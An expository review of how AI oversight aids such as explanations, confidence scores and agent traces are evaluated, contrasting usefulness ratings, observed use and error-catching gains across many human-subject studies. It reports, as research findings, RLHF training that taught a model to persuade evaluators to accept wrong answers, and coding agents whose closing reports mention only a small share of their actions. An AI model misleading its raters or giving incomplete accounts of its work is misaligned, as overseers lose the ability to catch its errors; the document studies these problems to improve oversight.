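# Reported usefulness, actual use and error-catching in the evaluation of AI oversight aids

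## Oversight aids and three ways of judging them

People who check the work of AI systems often have aids, such as an explanation of the AI's answer, a confidence score, quotes from sources or a log of the steps the system took. Designers hope these aids will help people catch more of the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by asking people whether the aid helped, watching what they do with it, or counting the mistakes they catch with and without it. These three methods can produce different results for the same aid.

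Suppose a doctor in an intensive care unit is treating a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse asks how much noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour. A screen shows a recommended dose that is far too high. Four panels beside the number explain it, including one on similar past patients and one on predicted mortality. The doctor glances at the panels, looks at the number again and prescribes that dose. On a questionnaire afterwards, she rates the explanations 3 out of 4 for usefulness.

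The scene is fictional, but it resembles the scenarios in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 19 intensive-care physicians worked through scenarios in a hospital's simulation suite while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze. They rated the explanations 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at them, though 19 people are too few to rule out a link. The missed overdose has a parallel in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, where doctors stopped unsafe AI advice more often than safe advice but let some of the unsafe advice through.

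### Who the overseers are

An overseer judges an AI system's output or actions and can accept, correct or reject them. Overseers are usually people, although AI systems now do some of the work too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is deliberate. Someone is assigned to monitor the system and needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it. They judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. The part that matters most for aids is what they call error detection, which means noticing that the system has gone wrong and deciding whether to override it.

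Overseers do quite different jobs. Raters score a model's outputs, often under time pressure, and the developer uses the scores to train or test the model. Reviewers check the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A typical reviewer is a programmer who gives a coding agent a task, does something else, and returns to a message about what the agent did. Other overseers are professionals who get AI advice on their own decisions, such as a doctor choosing a dose or an analyst who sees a fraud score before approving or declining an online purchase.

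Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people actually want, depends on all of these people, but most directly on the raters, because of a standard training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. This process has no direct measure of whether an output is correct, so if raters approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it highly and the original model learns to produce it.

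Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that this can happen without anyone intending it. A small model answered questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but in one version of the experiment the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. A designer might offer such arguments as an aid, but here training had made them better at persuading evaluators to accept wrong answers.

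The difficulty grows as models become more capable than the people who rate them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central challenge as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. Even if AI takes over the rating, developers may still need human input to train the AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them, according to *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Alignment researchers therefore have a strong interest in aids that let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system. They have an equally strong interest in testing those aids, because a bad one can leave the overseer worse off than having none.

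### What overseers get to look at

An oversight aid is anything an overseer sees, apart from the AI output itself, that should help them judge that output. In the intensive-care case, the recommended dose is the output and the four panels are the aids. The same kind of text can be an output in one case and an aid in another. If a second AI system checks the first one's answer and labels it "inaccurate", the label is an aid, because the overseer's job is still to judge the original answer.

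Feature-importance explanations show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a fraud score, a chart might show that an unusual delivery address pushed the score up and a long purchase history pulled it down. LIME and SHAP are two popular techniques for producing such charts. As the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) describes them, LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated one around a single case, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. SHAP calculates what each feature adds to the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the features. For text, the explanation often appears as highlighted words.

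A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences. For example, it might say that a claim is false because it gives a bridge's opening year as 1923, when the bridge opened in 1932. Some written explanations explain the AI's uncertainty instead of its verdict, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared the two kinds.

Quoted evidence leaves more of the reasoning to the overseer. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that searches the web and lists verbatim quotes, usually a couple of sentences long, with links to their sources. Raters were guaranteed that the quotes were genuine, but not that they were relevant or came from trustworthy pages.

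The same assistant can display a confidence score, for instance "low (65%)". To calculate it, the researchers ran the model 50 times on the same sentence, threw out badly formatted responses, and took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Such a score is useful to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 65% confidence are right about 65% of the time.

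A chain-of-thought display shows a model's step-by-step reasoning text. If a user asks how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium they visit four times a year, the display might list who needs a ticket, multiply the day price by four and subtract the cost of the passes. An overseer can notice that the model has included a ticket for a toddler who gets in free. However, the displayed reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer, and some products show only a summary of the reasoning text.

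Agents produce longer and messier material to inspect. An agent trace is the record of plans, actions and comments that an agent leaves while doing a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current systems include in traces: planned steps, descriptions of actions and the motives for them, summaries, references and browser screenshots. For coding agents, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates the agent's announced plan, the log of its executed actions and its closing report. The surrounding software records the log automatically, whereas the agent writes the plan and the report. Across 5,851 real programming sessions, the closing report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to leave things out, but a programmer who reads only the summary is overseeing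 a small part of the work.

Some of these aids are easier for an overseer to check than others. Anyone can compare a quotation with its source page, or a log entry with the file the agent changed. Written explanations, chains of thought and closing reports are more AI output, and can be wrong in the same ways as the answer they accompany. This is true even of aids designed to find faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviews earlier experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems.

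### Three families of measure

Reported usefulness is how much overseers say an aid helped them, usually on a rating scale. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), for example, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, then reported in an exit survey how helpful they found the AI's information for making those judgments. Such ratings are easy to collect and need no answer key. However, they may not match how much an aid actually helps, and in some studies they have failed to predict performance. People's sense of understanding can be similarly unreliable. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) found that explanations changed how predictable a system felt to people without changing how well they predicted it.

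Some questionnaires ask participants about their behaviour, and the answers can be mistaken for a measure of actual use. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* said they used the AI's explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. These figures are self-reports, so they depend on memory and self-knowledge just as helpfulness ratings do.

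Use is what overseers do with an aid, and it comes in degrees. They may only look at the aid, which an eye-tracker can record. They may act on it, for example by opening a cited page or going back to the original X-ray. Or they may change their decision because of it. To detect such changes, experimenters commonly ask for one decision before the AI's advice appears and another after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which worked this way. In that design, a changed decision shows the combined effect of the advice and everything displayed with it. Isolating an explanation's influence, meaning the difference it makes to decisions, requires comparing decisions on the same cases with and without the explanation, while showing the advice both times.

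Measures of use show whether the aid influenced the decision, but not whether that influence was good. A doctor who studies the panels for two minutes and accepts the overdose because of them would score high on these measures.

The error-catching gain is how much better reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones with an aid than without it. Alignment researchers usually care most about this measure, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because the experimenter needs both a ground truth, a correct answer against which to score each judgment, and comparable judgments made without the aid. Counting caught errors is not enough, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal-detection measures address this by estimating the ability to distinguish good outputs from bad separately from a general readiness to object. Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output or advice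 when one would have judged better without it, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output or advice that is right.

The doctor's four panels do well on reported usefulness (3 out of 4) and badly on use, at least if she only glanced at them. She missed the overdose, but she might have missed it without the panels too, so measuring their error-catching gain requires a comparison group of doctors who saw the same recommendation with no explanation. If half of those doctors caught the error and only a third of the doctors with panels did, the panels made things worse, even if the doctors rated them as useful. Conversely, a colleague who finds the panels irritating and barely looks at them might still notice that one of the "similar patients" weighs twice as much as his own patient, then check the dose and cut it. The panels would have prevented an overdose even though he would rate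 them 1 out of 4.

### A choice between two aids

The distinction between these three measures matters in practice because the best display on one measure is not always the best on another. In documented cases, a team choosing a display for its raters would have made a mistake by running only the cheapest test.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment on document matching, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. A team that relied on the questionnaire would have adopted the highlights, even though scoring the decisions would have led it to drop them. Scoring the decisions would also have made it easier to find the alternative that worked,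 a method built for the task that highlighted similar passages in the two documents. People made better decisions with this method than with either the score alone or the standard explanations.

Speed and confidence can mislead in the same way. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned an agent's trace, their 12 participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the original trace. The new design may still be the better choice for a company whose reviewers are short of time, but it is a poor one for anyone who treats a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the work is sound.

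Some aids do pass the harder test. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 participants were better at answering questions about what a coding agent had done and where it had gone wrong when they used a visual display of the agent's steps instead of the coding tool's ordinary log. A satisfaction survey could not have shown this, and few teams run anything more demanding. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Not all of them aimed to catch errors in individual outputs; many wanted to understand their data or build trust. About three quarters said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but only four had run a user study.

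## What usefulness ratings measure

Researchers often measure people's opinion of an explanation with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Participants rate how strongly they agree with each of eight statements. In the version that *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces, the first four concern whether participants understand how the model works and whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed enough and complete. The other four concern whether the explanations show how to use the model, are useful for the intended goals, show how accurate the model is, and help people judge when to trust it and when not to.

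Only one of these statements mentions usefulness, and only the last is directly about knowing when to object. If a researcher averages the answers, a participant who rates the last statement 1 out of 5 and the others 5 still scores 4.5.

Many researchers write their own single statements instead. Two studies of AI advice about food, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), offer an example for each of five attitudes.

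| Attitude | Statement that participants rated |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content." |
| Preference | "I would like to use this system frequently." |
| Trust | "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." |
| Felt understanding | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." |
| Ease | "I found this task difficult." (agreement means less ease) |

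Usefulness is the belief that the AI or the aid helped with the task, while preference is which system someone would choose. Trust is a readiness to rely on the AI. Felt understanding is the sense, which may be mistaken, of knowing how the AI works, and ease is how little effort the work seems to take. Some questions measure several of these attitudes at once. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), for example, participants said what share of their bonus they would give up to get the AI's suggestions if they did the task again.

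### The food experiments

Much of the current doubt about ratings goes back to a 2020 study in which Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered the same questions and was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Participants who saw explanations got the pictures for half of the session and the lists for the other half.

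In the first experiment, the 183 participants saw the correct answer about the food and an explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this kind of task to test whether people understand a system. Participants were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation used pictures or lists. They trusted the AI somewhat more with the pictures, and 62% would rather have used that version. 61% said the lists took more thinking.

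The second experiment was closer to real oversight. Its 102 participants made their own decisions about the food, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. This time, 68% found the ingredient lists more helpful than the pictures, 65% trusted them more and 63% preferred them. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with both explanations. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% with the lists. A team that relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the lists, and its reviewers would have accepted about 52 of every 100 wrong recommendations instead of 37.

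The first experiment suggested that the two explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the pictures, but neither result carried over to the real decision. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

The ratings did agree with performance on whether to show an explanation, though not on which one to show. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its recommendation (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). The group without explanations had only 19 people, so the evidence for the agreement is weaker than the evidence for the disagreement.

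Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the pictures and ten found them easier to understand, which is closer to the results of the prediction task than to those of the silent decision task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. If so, users who think aloud during a test may rate an aid differently than they would after working silently.

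### How the attitudes come apart

In the decision experiment, participants found the ingredient lists more helpful, trusted them more and preferred them, but felt that they understood the AI equally well with both explanations. Felt understanding therefore differed from usefulness, trust and preference. Ease also differed from these four measures, although showing this requires comparing groups that did different tasks. The people who predicted the AI found the lists more demanding, while the people who made real decisions did not rate the lists lower on any of the other four measures.

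An explanation that exposes an AI's mistake is useful, but it should lower the user's trust in the AI. For example, one of the study's ingredient lists showed that the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon, which is very useful to someone deciding whether to accept its answer. People can also prefer an assistant they do not trust. A fact-checker might prefer one that links to its sources because she distrusts it and wants to check its answers.

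A more recent experiment separates usefulness from preference. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also got an explanation with real content, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group got an empty explanation, for instance that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run, and a third got none. Everyone then did ten test cases without help.

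People who read the real explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who read the empty ones and 2.9 for those who read none. The difference between real explanations and none was not statistically significant for errors, but it was for the bonuses people earned. Yet people who read real explanations and people who read empty ones were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

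The correlation between ratings and errors depended on what the statements asked about. Agreement with three statements about enjoying the AI and being satisfied with it had almost no correlation with a person's errors (−0.07). For three statements about whether the explanations had helped, the correlation was −0.32, so people who felt helped tended to make fewer errors. This difference may not be a good reason to ask about help instead of enjoyment, because participants had seen their error and their bonus after every test case, before they filled in the questionnaire, and some may have concluded from a good score that the explanations had helped. That would also explain why the helpfulness ratings correlated with individual scores but did not differ significantly between the real explanations and the empty ones.

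### Predicting what a model will do

Some researchers measure understanding by testing whether people can predict a model's output on new inputs. A model is simulatable when they can, and a good explanation should make prediction easier. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader.

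Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared such tests with ratings. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from tables of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour, predicted its output on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The models were right in half the cases, so students could not succeed just by working out the true answer.

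The students tried five methods. LIME estimates how much each feature mattered in a single case. Anchor gives a rule, and the model very likely makes the same prediction whenever the rule applies. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The composite method combines the other four. Students rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

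| Method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Income: rating | Income: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +0.99 | 5.36 | +11.25 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.80 | 5.10 | +0.33 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.68 | 4.20 | +1.68 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.71 | 4.99 | +5.01 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.93 | 4.61 | +5.27 |

The margins of error are wide, about 9 to 13 points either way, and LIME's gain on the income data is the only one in the table clearly different from zero. The students also gave their highest rating to LIME on the income data. But they rated the composite method second on both tasks, and it brought no clear gain on either. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead of by type of data, the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test was also clear, although students had rated it lowest of the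 five on the income data.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were more likely to predict correctly after seeing an explanation they had rated highly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to make the ratings useful to a team. At the upper end, students would be roughly 15 points more likely to predict correctly after an explanation rated 6 than after one rated 3. Hase and Bansal acknowledged that they had not ruled out a link. Their rating question was also about felt understanding, so the result has less bearing on questions about whether an aid helped with a task.

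Researchers now apply the same before-and-after test to language models that explain their own answers, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). The results vary. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used other AI models as the predictors and found that ordinary explanations did not improve their predictions. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An earlier 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues had found a benefit, possibly because it used different tasks.

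The food experiments exposed another limit of simulatability for oversight. An overseer could predict perfectly which dose a model will recommend and still not know whether the dose is safe.

### Designs that make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* is the usual source for the idea that people dislike the designs that help them most. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. With the "cognitive forcing" designs, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

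When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these meals with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it in 49%, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with the ordinary designs. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people did equally well with both sets of designs.

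The study's average ratings barely differed between designs. The forcing designs scored 3.62 out of 5 for preference and 3.72 for trust, compared with 3.78 and 3.91 for the ordinary designs, and neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs more complex, but not more difficult to work with. People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when the AI was wrong, perhaps partly because people who trust an AI tend to follow its mistakes.

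A real trade-off appeared only among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking. They liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less, even though the designs cut their rate of following the AI to the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. The other participants' questionnaire answers gave no reason to reject the forcing designs and no indication that the designs prevented errors.

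### What better questionnaires can repair

Some of these results may be due to the questionnaires. Hoffman and colleagues used eight volunteers to test whether scores on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale differed between good and bad explanations. Researchers usually don't run such a test on single statements such as Buçinca's.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues at Georgia Tech used a much longer questionnaire and did find a link with performance. They had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent that was sometimes wrong. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation and an eighth saw none. Participants then rated 30 statements, such as "The explanations were useful" and "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process" (reverse-scored). People with higher totals tended to have answered more questions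 correctly (a correlation of 0.15, p = 0.01).

Ratings and performance were related here, but only weakly. Ratings correlated far more strongly with trust, at 0.56. Participants had also seen the correct answer and a running score after every question, so the same worry applies as with the pension experiment. The study also couldn't show whether better aids get higher questionnaire scores, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the eight groups. The questionnaire totals did differ, sometimes strangely. People who saw no explanations gave them an average of 158 out of 210, while people who saw probability scores gave an average of 145.

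Schuff and colleagues more carefully measured something narrower, how predictable a system feels. They started with 60 statements, cut and reworded them with the help of six experts and interviews with 25 people, and used a study with 200 participants to choose the final six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In a second study with 200 participants, the score had almost no correlation (0.05), before adjustment, with how well people predicted the system. After the researchers adjusted for trust, time spent and other factors, higher scores were associated with somewhat better predictions, and higher trust with worse ones. A questionnaire that combines trust and felt understanding into one score could hide both relationships.

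A well-built scale can therefore keep the attitudes apart. Researchers can also partly separate them with existing tools, as in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), where participants filled in the satisfaction scale and a separate trust scale. Using several statements for each attitude also reduces the effect of a careless answer or odd wording.

Participants can't report what they don't know, whatever rating scale they are given. When Schuff and colleagues made their system behave more randomly, participants' predictions got worse, but they found the system just as predictable. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after reading explanations, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

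In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some explanations less correct. Their 200 participants looked at curves and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. Highlighting was meant to mark the part of the curve behind the AI's decision. Some participants saw it in the right place, while others saw it shifted so that it overlapped the right place by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants then rated five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

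People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest (correlations of 0.65 to 0.83), but the ratings' correlations with prediction accuracy were 0.24 at most overall. These correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43 with correct highlighting, and most fell to around zero with shifted highlighting, so the ratings were least informative about accuracy when the explanations were bad. The group with the worst highlighting did no better than chance in 20 practice rounds with feedback, and then predicted the AI correctly 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

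## What it means to use an aid

An analyst checking a fraud score reads that an unusual delivery address pushed the score up. She may move on. She may look up the customer's past orders and find that he has sent parcels to that address before. She may then approve an order she would otherwise have declined. She can truthfully say later that she used the explanation, whether she only looked at it, acted on it or changed her decision because of it.

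Researchers need different measures for these three grades of use. They can check whether people look at an aid with an eye-tracker, which records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The total length of the fixations on one part of a screen is called the dwell time. Reading time is easier to collect, but it also includes time spent thinking about something else. Software can log actions, such as opening a source or zooming in on an image.

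Changed decisions are harder to detect, because nobody can observe what the analyst would have decided without the explanation.

### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, researchers often measure the change with a formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 200 ml of fluid an hour. An AI system recommends 300 ml, and she settles on 260 ml. She has moved 60 ml of the 100 ml between her original dose and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.6. It would be 0 if she had kept her own dose and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

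Psychologists first used the formula to study advice from other people, and they typically find an average weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. People usually move towards advice but give more weight to their own judgment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 to two AI advisers and 0.44 to a human expert.

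The formula is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate, and it can give very large values when the two are close. If the AI recommends 202 ml and the doctor goes from 200 ml to 210 ml, the weight is 5. Researchers handle such cases differently. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* counts every value above 1 as 1, while *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* leaves out the 3% of cases in which the final estimate fell outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* excludes cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart. Averages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

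Different behavior can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.5 could come from people who all moved halfway, or from a group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, separated these possibilities. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, showed them an AI-recommended portfolio, and let them revise their choice. About a fifth changed nothing. Of those who revised, 95% moved toward the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested adjustment.

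People who get a second chance to decide may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. To account for this, Choi and colleagues also randomly gave participants either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation and compared the two groups' final portfolios. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in the portfolios. Second thoughts alone could not explain this, since both groups had the same chance to revise.

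None of these figures separates the influence of the advice from that of an explanation shown beside it.

### The effect of the explanation itself

Choi and colleagues also compared recommendations with and without a short rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, made a similar comparison with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In one of the experiment's four arms, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw, respectively, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with an explanation.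 The explanation listed the five features that contributed most to the AI's classification of the patient. Every doctor worked in all four arms, with different patients in each, so the researchers could compare the doses different doctors chose for the same patient.

The AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml/h from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml/h. For the blood-pressure drug, the two shifts were the same to two decimal places. Nagendran and colleagues point out that only the difference between the two shifts can be attributed to the explanation, so here the explanation added nothing to the effect of the recommendation.

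The researchers counted a change of 50 ml/h up or down as 50, so these shifts do not show which way the doses moved. Random variation between doctors therefore adds to the total instead of cancelling out. For example, seeing other doctors' doses produced a shift of 70 ml/h, but the resulting doses did not differ significantly from the baseline. The results are good evidence that the explanation had no large overall effect, but weaker evidence that it affected nobody.

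After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful they found the explanations. These ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's recommendations when an explanation was present. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that reported usefulness was unrelated to "whether the XAI [explainable AI] actually influenced their prescriptions". This is one of the main results behind the argument that researchers should distrust self-reports.

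A doctor can follow an AI's recommendation without being influenced by its explanation. Nagendran and colleagues measured the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's dose. Suppose the AI recommends 150 ml/h. A doctor who would have prescribed 150 anyway has a distance of zero and appears to follow the AI perfectly, though the explanation had no effect on her. Another doctor would have prescribed 400 after seeing the recommendation alone, but the explanation persuades him to prescribe 250. He is still 100 ml/h from the AI's dose, so he appears less compliant, even though the explanation changed his prescription by 150. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that agreement with an AI doesn't show how its advice influenced people.

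A useful explanation can even increase the distance between a doctor's dose and the recommended one. Several doctors in the experiment said that the features in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor who noticed this might have trusted the recommendation less, chosen a dose further from it and reasonably called the explanation useful.

The result does show that doctors who liked the explanations did not follow the AI noticeably more closely. To test whether they were wrong about being influenced, researchers would need to know how much the explanations changed each doctor's doses. This experiment could not estimate that well, because each doctor saw only about three of the 12 main cases in each of the four arms.

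For the group as a whole, the ratings were quite accurate. Trainees rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 on average and senior doctors rated them 2.0, and the explanations had almost no effect on the average dose shift. A hospital that relied on these low ratings would have reached much the same conclusion as one that studied the prescriptions.

Explanations change decisions in some experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations influenced decisions, but this does not mean they helped people tell good advice from bad.

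### What looking can reveal

Eye-tracking may seem a more direct measure of whether people use an explanation than how far their decisions are from the AI's recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated six simulated patients. The doctors chose their doses, saw an AI recommendation surrounded by four explanations, and then confirmed or changed the doses. The recommendations were safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

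The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to establish with 19 doctors. The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but the gaze data gave no clear sign that the explanations were the reason. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, which limited how much they could help doctors notice a dangerous dose.

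The doctors' ratings didn't correlate with their gaze, and even a larger sample might not have shown what that means, because people also look longer at things that are hard to read. The doctors gave their lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, to the explanation that described similar past patients, but they looked at it about six times as much as expected for its size on the screen, the highest ratio of the four explanations. It was also one of the wordier ones. A chart of the most important features, which takes less time to read, received about three times the expected attention.

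People can also look at an aid without concentrating on it. People tend to blink less when they focus on something, and these doctors blinked about twice as often while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations as while looking at the patient, the chart and the vital-signs monitor. Neither blinking nor the number of fixations was clearly related to how much weight the doctors gave the AI's advice.

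Many studies assume that participants read what is on the screen, without measuring their attention. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) report finding that this assumption was wrong. Their online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, presented as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

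To test whether participants read the explanations carefully, the researchers hid an instruction in one of them during the study's second round. Participants who noticed it were supposed to choose the option that did not fit the data. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

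The results didn't support Spillner and colleagues' initial suspicion that participants had not taken the task seriously. Participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% of the time afterwards. Final choices made in less than two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent less time on the easy cases, so this doesn't prove that a quick look is as good as careful reading.

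The hidden instruction was also a harsh test. It appeared in the easiest case of the set, and the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to have consulted explanations mainly when they had something to resolve. This may be a sensible way to save time, but if the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, the reviewer will probably spend little time on the explanation that could have exposed it.

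### What people do next

People may check something after looking at an explanation and before changing a decision. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured all three steps in *Show me the evidence*, in an experiment that also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen. They then decided whether to rely on the AI's verdict or do more research, and ticked the sources of information they had based their decision on.

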